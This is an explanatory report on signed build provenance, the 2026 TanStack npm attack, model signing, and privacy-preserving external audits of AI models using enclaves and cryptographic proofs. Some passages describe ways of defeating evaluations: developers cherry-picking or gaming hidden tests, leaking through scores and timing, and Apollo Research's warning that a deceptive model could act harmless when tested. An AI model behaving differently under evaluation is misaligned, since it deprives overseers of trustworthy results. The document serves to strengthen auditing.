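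## What signed build records can and cannot prove

An evaluator needs to know that the software it installs came from the project it trusts, and later that the released model is the one it tested. Signed records can provide evidence of both. Provenance is a record of where, how and from what inputs a file was produced, and an attestation is a signed statement that others can check. These records can reveal that someone swapped a file after the build. But in May 2026, attackers published malicious software with valid records from the victim's own build system.

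### How a check works

Suppose an evaluator wants to install a package that sends test questions to a model. The package's maintainers use a build platform, such as GitHub's, which builds the package file from a specific commit of the source code. The platform then writes and signs a record containing the file's digest, the source repository, the commit, the workflow that ran and the build settings. The maintainers publish this record with the package.

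The evaluator downloads both and checks them before running anything. If f is the file, H(f) its digest, R the record and E the values the evaluator expects, the evaluator should accept the file only if

1. the signature on R is valid and belongs to a build platform that the evaluator trusts,
2. H(f) equals the digest in R, and
3. the other entries in R match E.

The signature check detects a false record, and the digest check detects a file changed after the build. The evaluator must also compare the record's contents with the expected values, because anyone can use GitHub's build platform. An attacker could copy the project's repository, add malicious code and build it there. The signature would be valid and the digest would match, but the record would contain the wrong repository. SLSA's *Build* guidance recommends comparing at least the build platform, the source repository, the type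 of build and any settings supplied from outside the platform. The evaluator has to know the right values in advance, for example by noting them when it first reviews the package.

Another project, in-toto, provides a common format for the statements, so one tool can read records from many platforms. A third, Sigstore, lets a workflow sign without keeping a permanent signing key. The workflow proves its identity with a temporary token, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. A thief who broke in later would find no signing key, but one who took the token before it expired could sign as the project.

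### SLSA's tracks and levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification that grades how far people can trust such records. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The current version, 1.2, has two tracks. The Build track covers the step from source code to finished package, and the Source track covers how the code itself changes. The Source track is new in this version, although the first draft of SLSA included some of the same requirements (SLSA, 2025).

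| Level | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the project built the package | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing secrets | Makes tampering during the build much harder |
| Source L1 | A version control system | Identifies each version of the code exactly |
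| Source L2 | A preserved history, with a signed record of each change | Shows who changed the code and when |
| Source L3 | Rules that the platform enforces continuously | Gives evidence that the project's own rules applied |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Makes it harder for one insider to add malicious code |

The step from Build L2 to L3 matters most for the attacks of 2026. A build runs code that the project chose, including tests and third-party packages. At L2, that code may be able to access the signing identity or leave something behind that alters the next build. L3 forbids both. On GitHub, a project can reach L3 by handing the build to a shared workflow written outside the project, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

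A package's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of the packages it uses. If a test harness installs 200 packages and 180 of them have good build records, an attacker can still target the other 20. SLSA's *Current activities* describes a draft Dependency track that would grade how an organisation brings in other people's packages, and a draft Build Environment track for detecting tampering with the build machines.

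### Redirected labels and stolen publishing keys

In the attacks on tj-actions and Trivy, intruders moved version labels to malicious commits. Build records would have been of limited use, because GitHub can run an action directly from its repository, without a separate package file to check. SLSA's Source track is more relevant because it requires a project to stop anyone from moving or deleting its tags, which are the labels for releases. SLSA's definition of a tag excludes labels that can be moved.

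An intruder with enough privileges might have turned that protection off first. The Source track requires evidence that a project has enforced its rules continuously, so a careful user could have noticed the gap. But an ordinary workflow downloads whatever the label points to without checking that evidence. Pinning the action to an exact commit gives the evaluator the same protection with much less work.

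Signed build records would have been more useful against the malicious LiteLLM releases, which the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. The attackers could have copied an old record, but its digest would not have matched the new file. A new record from outside LiteLLM's build system would have listed the wrong repository or workflow. SLSA's specification makes the same argument about Codecov, which makes software for measuring test coverage. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location Codecov's users downloaded it from, and a record would have shown that the file didn't come from the usual build.

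This protection works only if users reject packages with no record. LiteLLM was not yet signing its releases in March 2026, so an unsigned release would have looked normal. If users had insisted on records from LiteLLM's build system, the attackers could instead have tried to publish from inside that system, where the malicious version of Trivy apparently ran.

### TanStack's valid records

Attackers did this to TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes on 11 May 2026.

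One of TanStack's workflows ran code from proposed changes before anyone reviewed it. The attacker used this to put malicious files in a cache of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used. The attacker then made the proposal look empty and closed it. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the release workflow started and loaded the cache. The malicious code took the temporary token that proved the workflow's identity and used it to publish to npm.

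TanStack used trusted publishing, so it had no permanent npm key to steal, but the attackers didn't need one. TanStack now points out that trusted publishing doesn't include a review of each release. Once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the workflow can get permission to publish. Evaluators therefore need to keep caches as well as scanners away from the publishing job.

In its account, TanStack confirms that npm accepted the releases as coming from the official workflow, but doesn't mention whether they carried valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a post by the specification's maintainers, reports that they did. The attacker used the same token to sign through Sigstore, and the records correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build platform. A user who ran all three checks would have accepted the malicious packages.

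The security company StepSecurity, which detected the attack, reported that the packages had valid records at Build L3. SLSA's maintainers say npm's own records reach only L2, as SLSA described them when GitHub launched them in 2023. The maintainers have an interest in defending their highest level, but the written requirements support them. L3 forbids one build from altering a cache that another build uses, so a platform that met it would have blocked this attack.

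L3 would not have helped if the malicious code had reached the release workflow another way, such as inside a scanner or package that the project chose to install. The platform would then have signed an accurate record of a malicious build.

The best clue to the attack was outside the signed build records. The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, so both runs of the release workflow failed and skipped their normal publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. SLSA's maintainers say an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers about half an hour after the first malicious release. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's view that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests had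 passed.

A second build could also have exposed the packages. Organisations called rebuilders build software again from the same source on their own machines. A rebuilder would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache, so its files would have differed from the malicious ones. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one builder, and three builders are independent, the chance of compromising all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three run the same vulnerable software, that chance could be as high as 5%. Comparing files also works only if the build produces exactly the same file every time, which many projects can't yet achieve.

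### How the attack reached OpenAI

The malicious packages searched each machine for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and other keys, according to the OSV advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices, used their access to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories, and stole a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials.

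The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Anyone who obtained them could have signed a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates, checked that nobody had misused them and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It also worked with platform providers to block new notarisations under the old certificate. Notarisation is a separate check by Apple, and macOS by default blocks apps that haven't passed it, so this protected users against any fake app that a signature check alone might have accepted.

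After an earlier attack on a JavaScript library called Axios, OpenAI had begun to introduce software that checks the provenance of new packages and a setting that delays their installation. OpenAI says these controls, which the two infected devices did not have yet, would have prevented the download. The delay would probably have been more useful, because the packages would have passed an ordinary provenance check, but researchers exposed them within the hour.

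The attack affected the monitoring company Grafana Labs as well as OpenAI. Grafana Labs concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attack had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. It hired Mandiant for an independent audit.

None of these companies was evaluating a model when the malware arrived, but an evaluator whose transcript viewer used a TanStack package could have lost a model key in the same way. Users who had pinned an older version were safe. For most of the affected packages, the last good version was almost two months old.

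### Why few people may be checking

There appears to be no good public figure for how often users verify provenance before installing a package. The number of packages with provenance records doesn't measure this, because a record can stay on npm for years without anyone checking the package file against it.

Research on adoption has focused on obstacles. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna et al., 2024) examines problems that people raised while trying to use SLSA. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) summarises the study as an analysis of over 1,500 GitHub issues and discussions, which showed poor support in existing tools, ambiguous specifications and reluctance within organisations. Tamanna and colleagues called for more automation, and for research into how volunteers can keep up these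 practices without abandoning their projects.

The sample includes only people who cared enough about SLSA to write about it on GitHub, so it is good evidence of the difficulties they met but can't show how many projects never tried SLSA. Kalu and colleagues interviewed people in industry and found that signing tools were available but developers often didn't know about them or resisted using them.

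Checking build records also creates work when nothing is wrong. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides from a practitioner's talk, warns that teams immediately run into missing records and signature errors, and recommends introducing the checks one team at a time. If an evaluator's test stops because a harmless package has no record, somebody will be tempted to turn the check off.

Several reports on the TanStack attack got the level wrong, which suggests that even specialists find the levels confusing. Few workflows pin their actions, even though pinning is much simpler than verifying a record, so verification is probably no more common.

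SLSA's maintainers accept that few organisations can check every record for every package they use. They suggest that a trusted verifier could check the records and publish one signed summary for others to rely on. This could suit small evaluation companies, but any mistake by the verifier would affect all of them. An evaluator could begin with the packages that run beside its model keys, and reject any new version that lacks a record if earlier versions had one.

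### Signing a model

SLSA defines an artifact as a fixed piece of data, so its methods can cover a model as well as a program. OpenSSF's Model Signing project provides tools for signing models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the list of tokens. The signer computes a digest for each file, puts the digests in a list and signs the list. A user who downloads the model computes the digests again and compares them with the signed list.

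A signature could have helped people recognise the fake copy of an OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found on Hugging Face, but only if they expected OpenAI's signature and refused to use the model without it. The attackers could have added a valid signature of their own. A model with a hidden trigger can also have a valid signature, because the signer may not know about the trigger or may have put it there.

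A signature on the finished files doesn't show how the developer made them. A training record would have to include the training data, the code, the settings and any earlier model that training started from. For fine-tuning, the record should contain digests of both the original and the new weights. Someone could then trace a model back through each round of training until they reached a round without a record. An artifact's SLSA level doesn't cover the artifacts it was built from, so a carefully recorded round of fine-tuning can start from a model of unknown origin.

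The build platform matters for models too. If Hugging Face's conversion service had kept a signing key on the machine that opened untrusted files, malicious code could have altered a model and signed a false record of the conversion. Following Build L3's rule against exposing signing secrets to the build would have protected the key, but the code might still have altered the model.

Independent rebuilding is rarely practical for large models. An outsider would need the developer's data and code and enough computing power to repeat the training. Even then, small differences in the order of calculations can change the final weights. SLSA's specification calls independent rebuilding unacceptable in many cases for ordinary closed-source software, because the owner would have to share the source. An outsider therefore depends on a record written by the developer's own systems.

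### An example of an audit record

The same method can connect an evaluator's report to the exact model and test behind it. Take the earlier example of a model that completed 60 of 200 dangerous tasks. The evaluator and the developer agree on four digests: m for the model's weights, c for the test code including the grader, t for the tasks and r for the file of answers and scores. They join these end to end and compute one more digest,

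D = H(m ‖ c ‖ t ‖ r),

where ‖ means joining. Both of them sign D. Changing any of the four files would change its digest and therefore D as well. With a common type of digest that is 256 bits long, the chance that an altered file would match by accident is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

Six months later, an auditor collects the files again. The invented digests below show only the first four characters:

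| Item | In the signed record | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (m) | 7c1e | b402 |
| Test code (c) | a95d | a95d |
| Tasks (t) | 30f8 | 30f8 |
| Answers and scores (r) | e6b1 | 19ca |

The first mismatch shows that the weights in use are not the ones the evaluator tested. The developer may have trained the model further, which could have made it more dangerous. But converting the file or quantizing the weights would also change the digest. A digest doesn't show how large a change was, so altering one weight produces a mismatch just as replacing the whole model does. The developer could explain the mismatch with a signed record of a conversion from 7c1e to b402. The auditor could repeat the conversion or, if the developer had trained the model further, ask the evaluator to repeat the most important tests.

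The second mismatch shows that somebody changed the results file after both sides had signed. The auditor can ask both sides for their saved copies, look for one whose digest begins e6b1, and compare the two files line by line. The change might be an honest correction, but then the evaluator should have issued a new record and kept the old one.

If the test code had changed, the evaluator could score the saved answers with both versions to see whether the results differed. If the tasks had changed, the old and new scores would not be comparable until somebody identified which tasks differed.

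If the two sides sign only at the end, the evaluator could try several sets of tasks and keep the one with the most convenient result. They could instead sign m, c and t before the test and add r afterwards. Numbering the runs would make it harder to leave one out. A fuller record would cover the system prompt, the safety filters and the software that runs the model.

A digest can also reveal a file's contents if there are few possibilities for what the file contains. If a file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 200, anyone with the digest could compute the digest of each of the 201 possible files and see which one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the digest, and keeping that number secret until it needs to prove what was in the file.

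### What matching digests leave open

Even if all four digests matched, the model could still be dangerous. The record would show that the model completed 60 of these tasks in this test, but a user with more time or better tools might get it to complete more. The test could also be unsound. If somebody had tampered with the grader before the evaluator signed the record, the altered grader and its false scores would still match their digests.

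A signed build record can't show whether confidential files have leaked, because copying a file doesn't change its digest. If someone stole the tasks, transcripts or model weights, every later check would still succeed. Someone who steals a signing key can also produce valid signatures until the owner notices and revokes the key. Evaluators therefore need access logs, short-lived credentials and a way to learn about leaks.

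The weakest entry in the example is m. Evaluators who test a closed model through an API can compute the digests of their own code, tasks and results, but they can't compute m without the weights, so the developer has to supply it. By signing m, the developer takes responsibility for the claim, and a later contradiction would be embarrassing or a breach of contract. But the signature can't show that the API was running those weights during the test. Showing that would take something like hardware that can attest to what it is running.

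## Ways to let auditors test a model without holding it

An auditor with a copy of a model's weights could compute the weights' digest and run every test in private. But if the copy leaked, the developer could never get it back, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its tests secret.

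There are four alternatives to giving auditors the model. The developer can offer an interface that returns selected internals, or let the auditor work on its premises or machines. The two can also run the model and the tests in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can attest to what is running. Or the developer can run the test itself and supply a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly.

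| Arrangement | What the auditor can measure | What can leak | Whom each side must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Answers and chosen internals | Tests to the developer, design details to the auditor | Each other | Building the interface |
| Work on site | Potentially everything, including documents and staff practice | Tests to the developer, know-how to the auditor | Each other | Staff time and supervision |
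| Enclave | Whatever both sides approve | The results, and anything a hardware flaw exposes | The chip maker and usually the cloud company | Agreeing on code, and some computing |
| Cryptographic proof | One fixed calculation | The result, the model's architecture and often the tests | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Very heavy computing |

### Why auditors hide their tests

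Most proposals for outside testing protect only the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that auditors need protection too. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_A the information the auditor needs from the developer. P_A and R_D are the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

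P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The auditor may need the model's activations, for example. The developer seldom needs to read the tests, but it does want to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch, and that reveals the tests.

A developer that has seen the tests may train its model on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, keep a separate "semi-private" set of questions for models they can reach only through a developer's API, because they assume those questions might leak. Another reason to keep some tests secret from everyone is that they contain dangerous material, such as details of cyberattacks.

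Knowing how a test works can be enough for a developer to spoil it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering position, and made the cars run differently on the road. An AI developer could treat tests differently without such software, because it already knows which requests come from the evaluator.

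Developers can reasonably object to hidden tests. After METR's predecessor tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer could instead give the auditor more information about the model. Hidden tests also make it harder for outsiders to notice a badly designed test, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet auditors. An auditor could also show the developer some of the tests afterwards, so that the developer can fix the problems they found. The auditor would then write new tests for the next model.

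### Interfaces and on-site work

Through a restricted interface, an auditor might request the activations in one layer while the model reads a prompt, to check whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The developer's servers run the computation and return only the types of data the developer has agreed to share. This runs at close to normal speed and the weights stay on the developer's servers, but log-probabilities and logits can reveal some of the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest addressing this risk through contracts, or with software that detects the systematic queries needed to extract that information.

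The auditor gets much less protection. Every prompt goes to the developer's servers, and the auditor can't verify a promise not to store it. In 2023, OpenMined's founder Andrew Trask and others proposed a more flexible interface that would let auditors send their own code, but the developer would have to read and approve all of it. The auditor also has to trust the developer to return genuine activations from the right model.

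Working on site has the same weakness if the auditor types its tests into the developer's machines. But an auditor on site can also interview staff, read internal reports and see whether people follow the security rules, which no enclave or proof can do. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms, escorts and bans on wireless connections from visitors' devices. These safeguards need experienced staff, whom the developer may not have or be able to spare.

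### An enclave audit step by step

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to derive a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so in principle the company that owns the server can't read it. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, an audit goes roughly as follows.

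1. The two sides agree on the software that will run in the enclave. If they can build it from public source code and get an identical file every time, each side knows what digest to expect.
2. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. The hardware records the digest of each layer of software as it loads, then signs a report of them. The report also includes a random number from the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
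4. Each side compares the report with the digests it expects. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
5. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The weakest entry in a signed audit record is the digest of the model's weights. An enclave can strengthen it by computing the digest from the model it actually runs. But the developer still chooses which model to send and could send one that differs from the model it sells.

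Step 5 is difficult when the code is a trade secret. The developer doesn't want to show how its model works, and the auditor doesn't want to run hidden code that might copy the tests. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that multiplies two matrices, but not one that opens a network connection.

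### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of such an audit and measured its overhead. Their design has three stages. In the optional first stage, an enclave quantizes the developer's model to shrink it and signs a statement linking the digests of the original and quantized versions. In the second, another enclave runs the auditor's tests on the model and publishes the score in a public log, together with the digests of the model, the test code and the data. In the third, the developer serves the model to users from an enclave that loads only a model whose digest matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

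The third stage addresses the risk that the developer tests one model and deploys another, but it would require the developer to run its public service in enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than one audit.

The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These have no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits and used ordinary processors. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

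| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for the four cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is 5.80/0.12, or about 48 times.

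At these rates, the earlier hypothetical evaluation, with 150,000 replies of about 1,000 tokens each, would take one enclave more than two and a half years and cost $8,700. One GPU would take about nine days and cost $180. The prototype therefore shows that the method works for small tests of small models.

The lower accuracy is also a problem. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could account for some of the gap between 51.4% and 58.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to lower precision and a shorter limit on the text the model could handle. If a developer audited a quantized model and then deployed the full one, the signed statement would correctly link the two, but the score might understate the deployed model's capabilities.

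Newer enclaves can include a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to reduce the overhead to about five times, while Trask and colleagues quote a figure of less than 5% from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the GPUs. These figures are so far apart that somebody should measure the overhead of a complete audit.

### Pilots with developers and AI institutes

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran the first such pilot with a developer in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which involved Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, with GPT-2 (released in 2019) as the model and five rows from a biology dataset as the test data. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest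 preparing and approving the computation. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about harms specific to Singapore. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*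 adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

The technical paper by Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, describes gaps in that protection. Google could not rewrite all its code to use only open-source functions, so the evaluators could not inspect some of it or limit it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and the evaluators relied on Google's own service to sign and check the attestation report.

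Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The arrangement was still better for the evaluators than an ordinary API, because Google would have had to defeat its own safeguards to read their prompts. Using another company's cloud would give evaluators more independence, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

The pilot also used only one GPU, whereas the largest models need many, and the paper gives no test scores. Both pilots were limited to sending prompts to a model and collecting its answers. Auditors could also study a model's activations or fine-tune it inside an enclave, but neither pilot tested this. Testing agents would be harder because they act on other machines, which would also need to be inside the protected system.

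Other organisations are working on the same methods. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has also used its software with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards. For ordinary use of models, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and a design published by Anthropic. If developers adopt enclaves to protect customers' data, auditing in them should become cheaper.

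### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, C, to its weights, θ. Like a digest, the commitment conceals the weights but makes it impractical to swap them later. The developer then runs the model on a set of test texts, S, gets a score, v, and proves that it knows weights for which

C = Commit(θ) and f(A, θ, S) = v,

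where A is the model's architecture and f is the agreed way of running and scoring it. A sound proof system makes it practically impossible to prove a false score. "Zero knowledge" means that the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. The proof is also short enough for the auditor to check without repeating the calculation.

South and colleagues proposed this kind of proof for model evaluations in 2024. Schnabl and colleagues say the method is orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. It is slow because the proof has to cover every step of the arithmetic, and a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token. Bucknall and colleagues write that the 2024 proposal let the developer see the whole audit, so it protected the weights but not the tests.

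A more recent paper, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), designs proofs for large language models, including proofs of statements that compare two versions of a model. The test texts and the model's architecture are still public. If the auditor asks for the commitment before revealing the tests, the developer cannot train the committed model on them, but the auditor will need new tests for the next model. A developer that keeps its architecture secret might not agree to reveal it.

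These proofs suit fixed calculations, such as how well a model predicts a set of texts, but not tests that depend on a human grader or on how other computers respond to an agent. They also apply only to the committed weights. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to prove that the answers it sells came from those weights, and each proof would take a similar amount of computation.

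### Attacks on enclaves and the vendors' replies

Enclaves avoid most of that cost by relying on hardware, and researchers repeatedly broke the leading designs in 2025 and 2026. The attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker has to touch the server:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access, older memory | Broke memory protection | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
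| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access | Extracted secret keys, including attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TDXRay (April 2026) | Control of the host | Inferred private data from patterns of memory use | Intel: software in the enclave can prevent it |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server and brief physical access | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel's TDX | Researchers coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD |
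| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the host | Read secrets from AMD's enclaves | AMD is issuing fixes |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | Read and changed memory, and forged attestation, on AMD's enclaves | AMD is issuing fixes |

The physical attacks use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 and that the stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. The DDRop device costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, so an attacker can make the processor accept old data as current.

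The chip makers have mostly declined to defend against such devices. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported that software updates can't fix Battering RAM, and Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically. AMD has made at least one exception, offering fixes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for a different attack that also requires physical access.

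The vendors respond differently to software attacks by a malicious host, since enclaves are supposed to withstand these. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall to August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), but customers also need updates from their server makers, which AMD was still preparing in November. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to whoever writes the software inside the enclave, which in an audit means the developer and the auditor.

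Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large cloud company has little reason to open up a server and spy on one client. In an audit, the server may belong to the developer being tested, which would have physical access and a reason to look at the questions. Google's pilot used Intel's TDX, the design that DDRop can break. Nobody appears to have used any of these attacks against an audit, and Google staff helped to discover some of them. But evaluators would be safer if they rejected attestation reports from machines with outdated firmware, and if a neutral company ran the server in a guarded room.

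Attestation also has a weakness that doesn't involve breaking into the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports TU Dresden research finding that a common way of connecting to enclaves checks what software is running but not where, so an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. An auditor could therefore send its tests to the wrong machine even after a successful check.

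Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. This would make a false result less likely, because an attacker would have to break every design to forge all the results. But the weights or tests would leak if any one design failed. If each of three designs independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If both sides let a neutral intermediary see everything, they would not have to depend on the chips, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to give up that much control.

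### What the results can carry out

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and the result carries information. If it can take K different values, it can carry up to

log₂ K

bits. A score from 0 to 200 carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. Suppose that an auditor's hidden code ignored the test and used the score to report the model's width. A 16-bit number would fit into three runs. The list of approved functions would not stop this, because the code would only do arithmetic and send its answer through the permitted route. The same trick could hardly steal the weights, since the prototype's 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 billion bits and would need over 4 billion runs.

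A developer can also use scores to beat a test it has never seen. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. Suppose a developer put 27 equally dangerous models through a hidden test of 200 tasks, and each had a true score of 30%. The standard error would be about 3.2 percentage points. The lowest of the 27 scores would typically be about two standard errors below the average, or roughly 24%. The developer could release that model as the safest, although it was no safer than the rest. To prevent this, the auditor can limit the number of runs and publish every score.

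Full answers carry far more information than scores. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The enclave hid the text from Google, but it gave AVERI as much material for distillation as the same answers from an API would have. Grading inside the enclave and releasing only the score would withhold that material, but the auditor could no longer read the answers to check whether the grader had made mistakes or been tampered with. Releasing a small random sample of answers with the score would be a compromise.

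Timing can also leak information. A refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so a cloud company that could time each reply might estimate how often the model refused. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that larger systems could leak more, because the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal details of the model's design. Making every reply take as long as the longest one would hide the refusals, but the auditor or the developer would have to pay for the idle hardware.

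## What standards, laws and contracts require of auditors

Enclaves can limit what leaks during an audit, but the developer and the auditor must still agree on how much the auditor may see and how well it must protect what it learns. They settle most of this in contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### The case for deeper access

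Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, an auditor who can only query a model can try a limited number of inputs, and the auditor's own assumptions influence which ones. The auditor may also misjudge why the model gave a particular answer. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see the model's internals and information about its training and safety filters.

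The limit on inputs matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one request in a million. The hypothetical evaluation with 150,000 exchanges would have only a 14% chance of finding the problem, while a service that handled a billion requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. An auditor with access to the model's internals could search for inputs that cause the failure instead of relying on chance.

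More queries don't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless during an evaluation and change its behaviour after release, so it recommends giving outside evaluators white-box access.

In September 2026, Apollo Research went further and asked for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by querying the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

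Apollo is right about the timing, but embedded evaluators might not have stopped the attack either. OpenAI's own staff had several warnings between May and July but continued testing. An outsider seeing the same warnings might have taken them more seriously, but would still have had to persuade someone with authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

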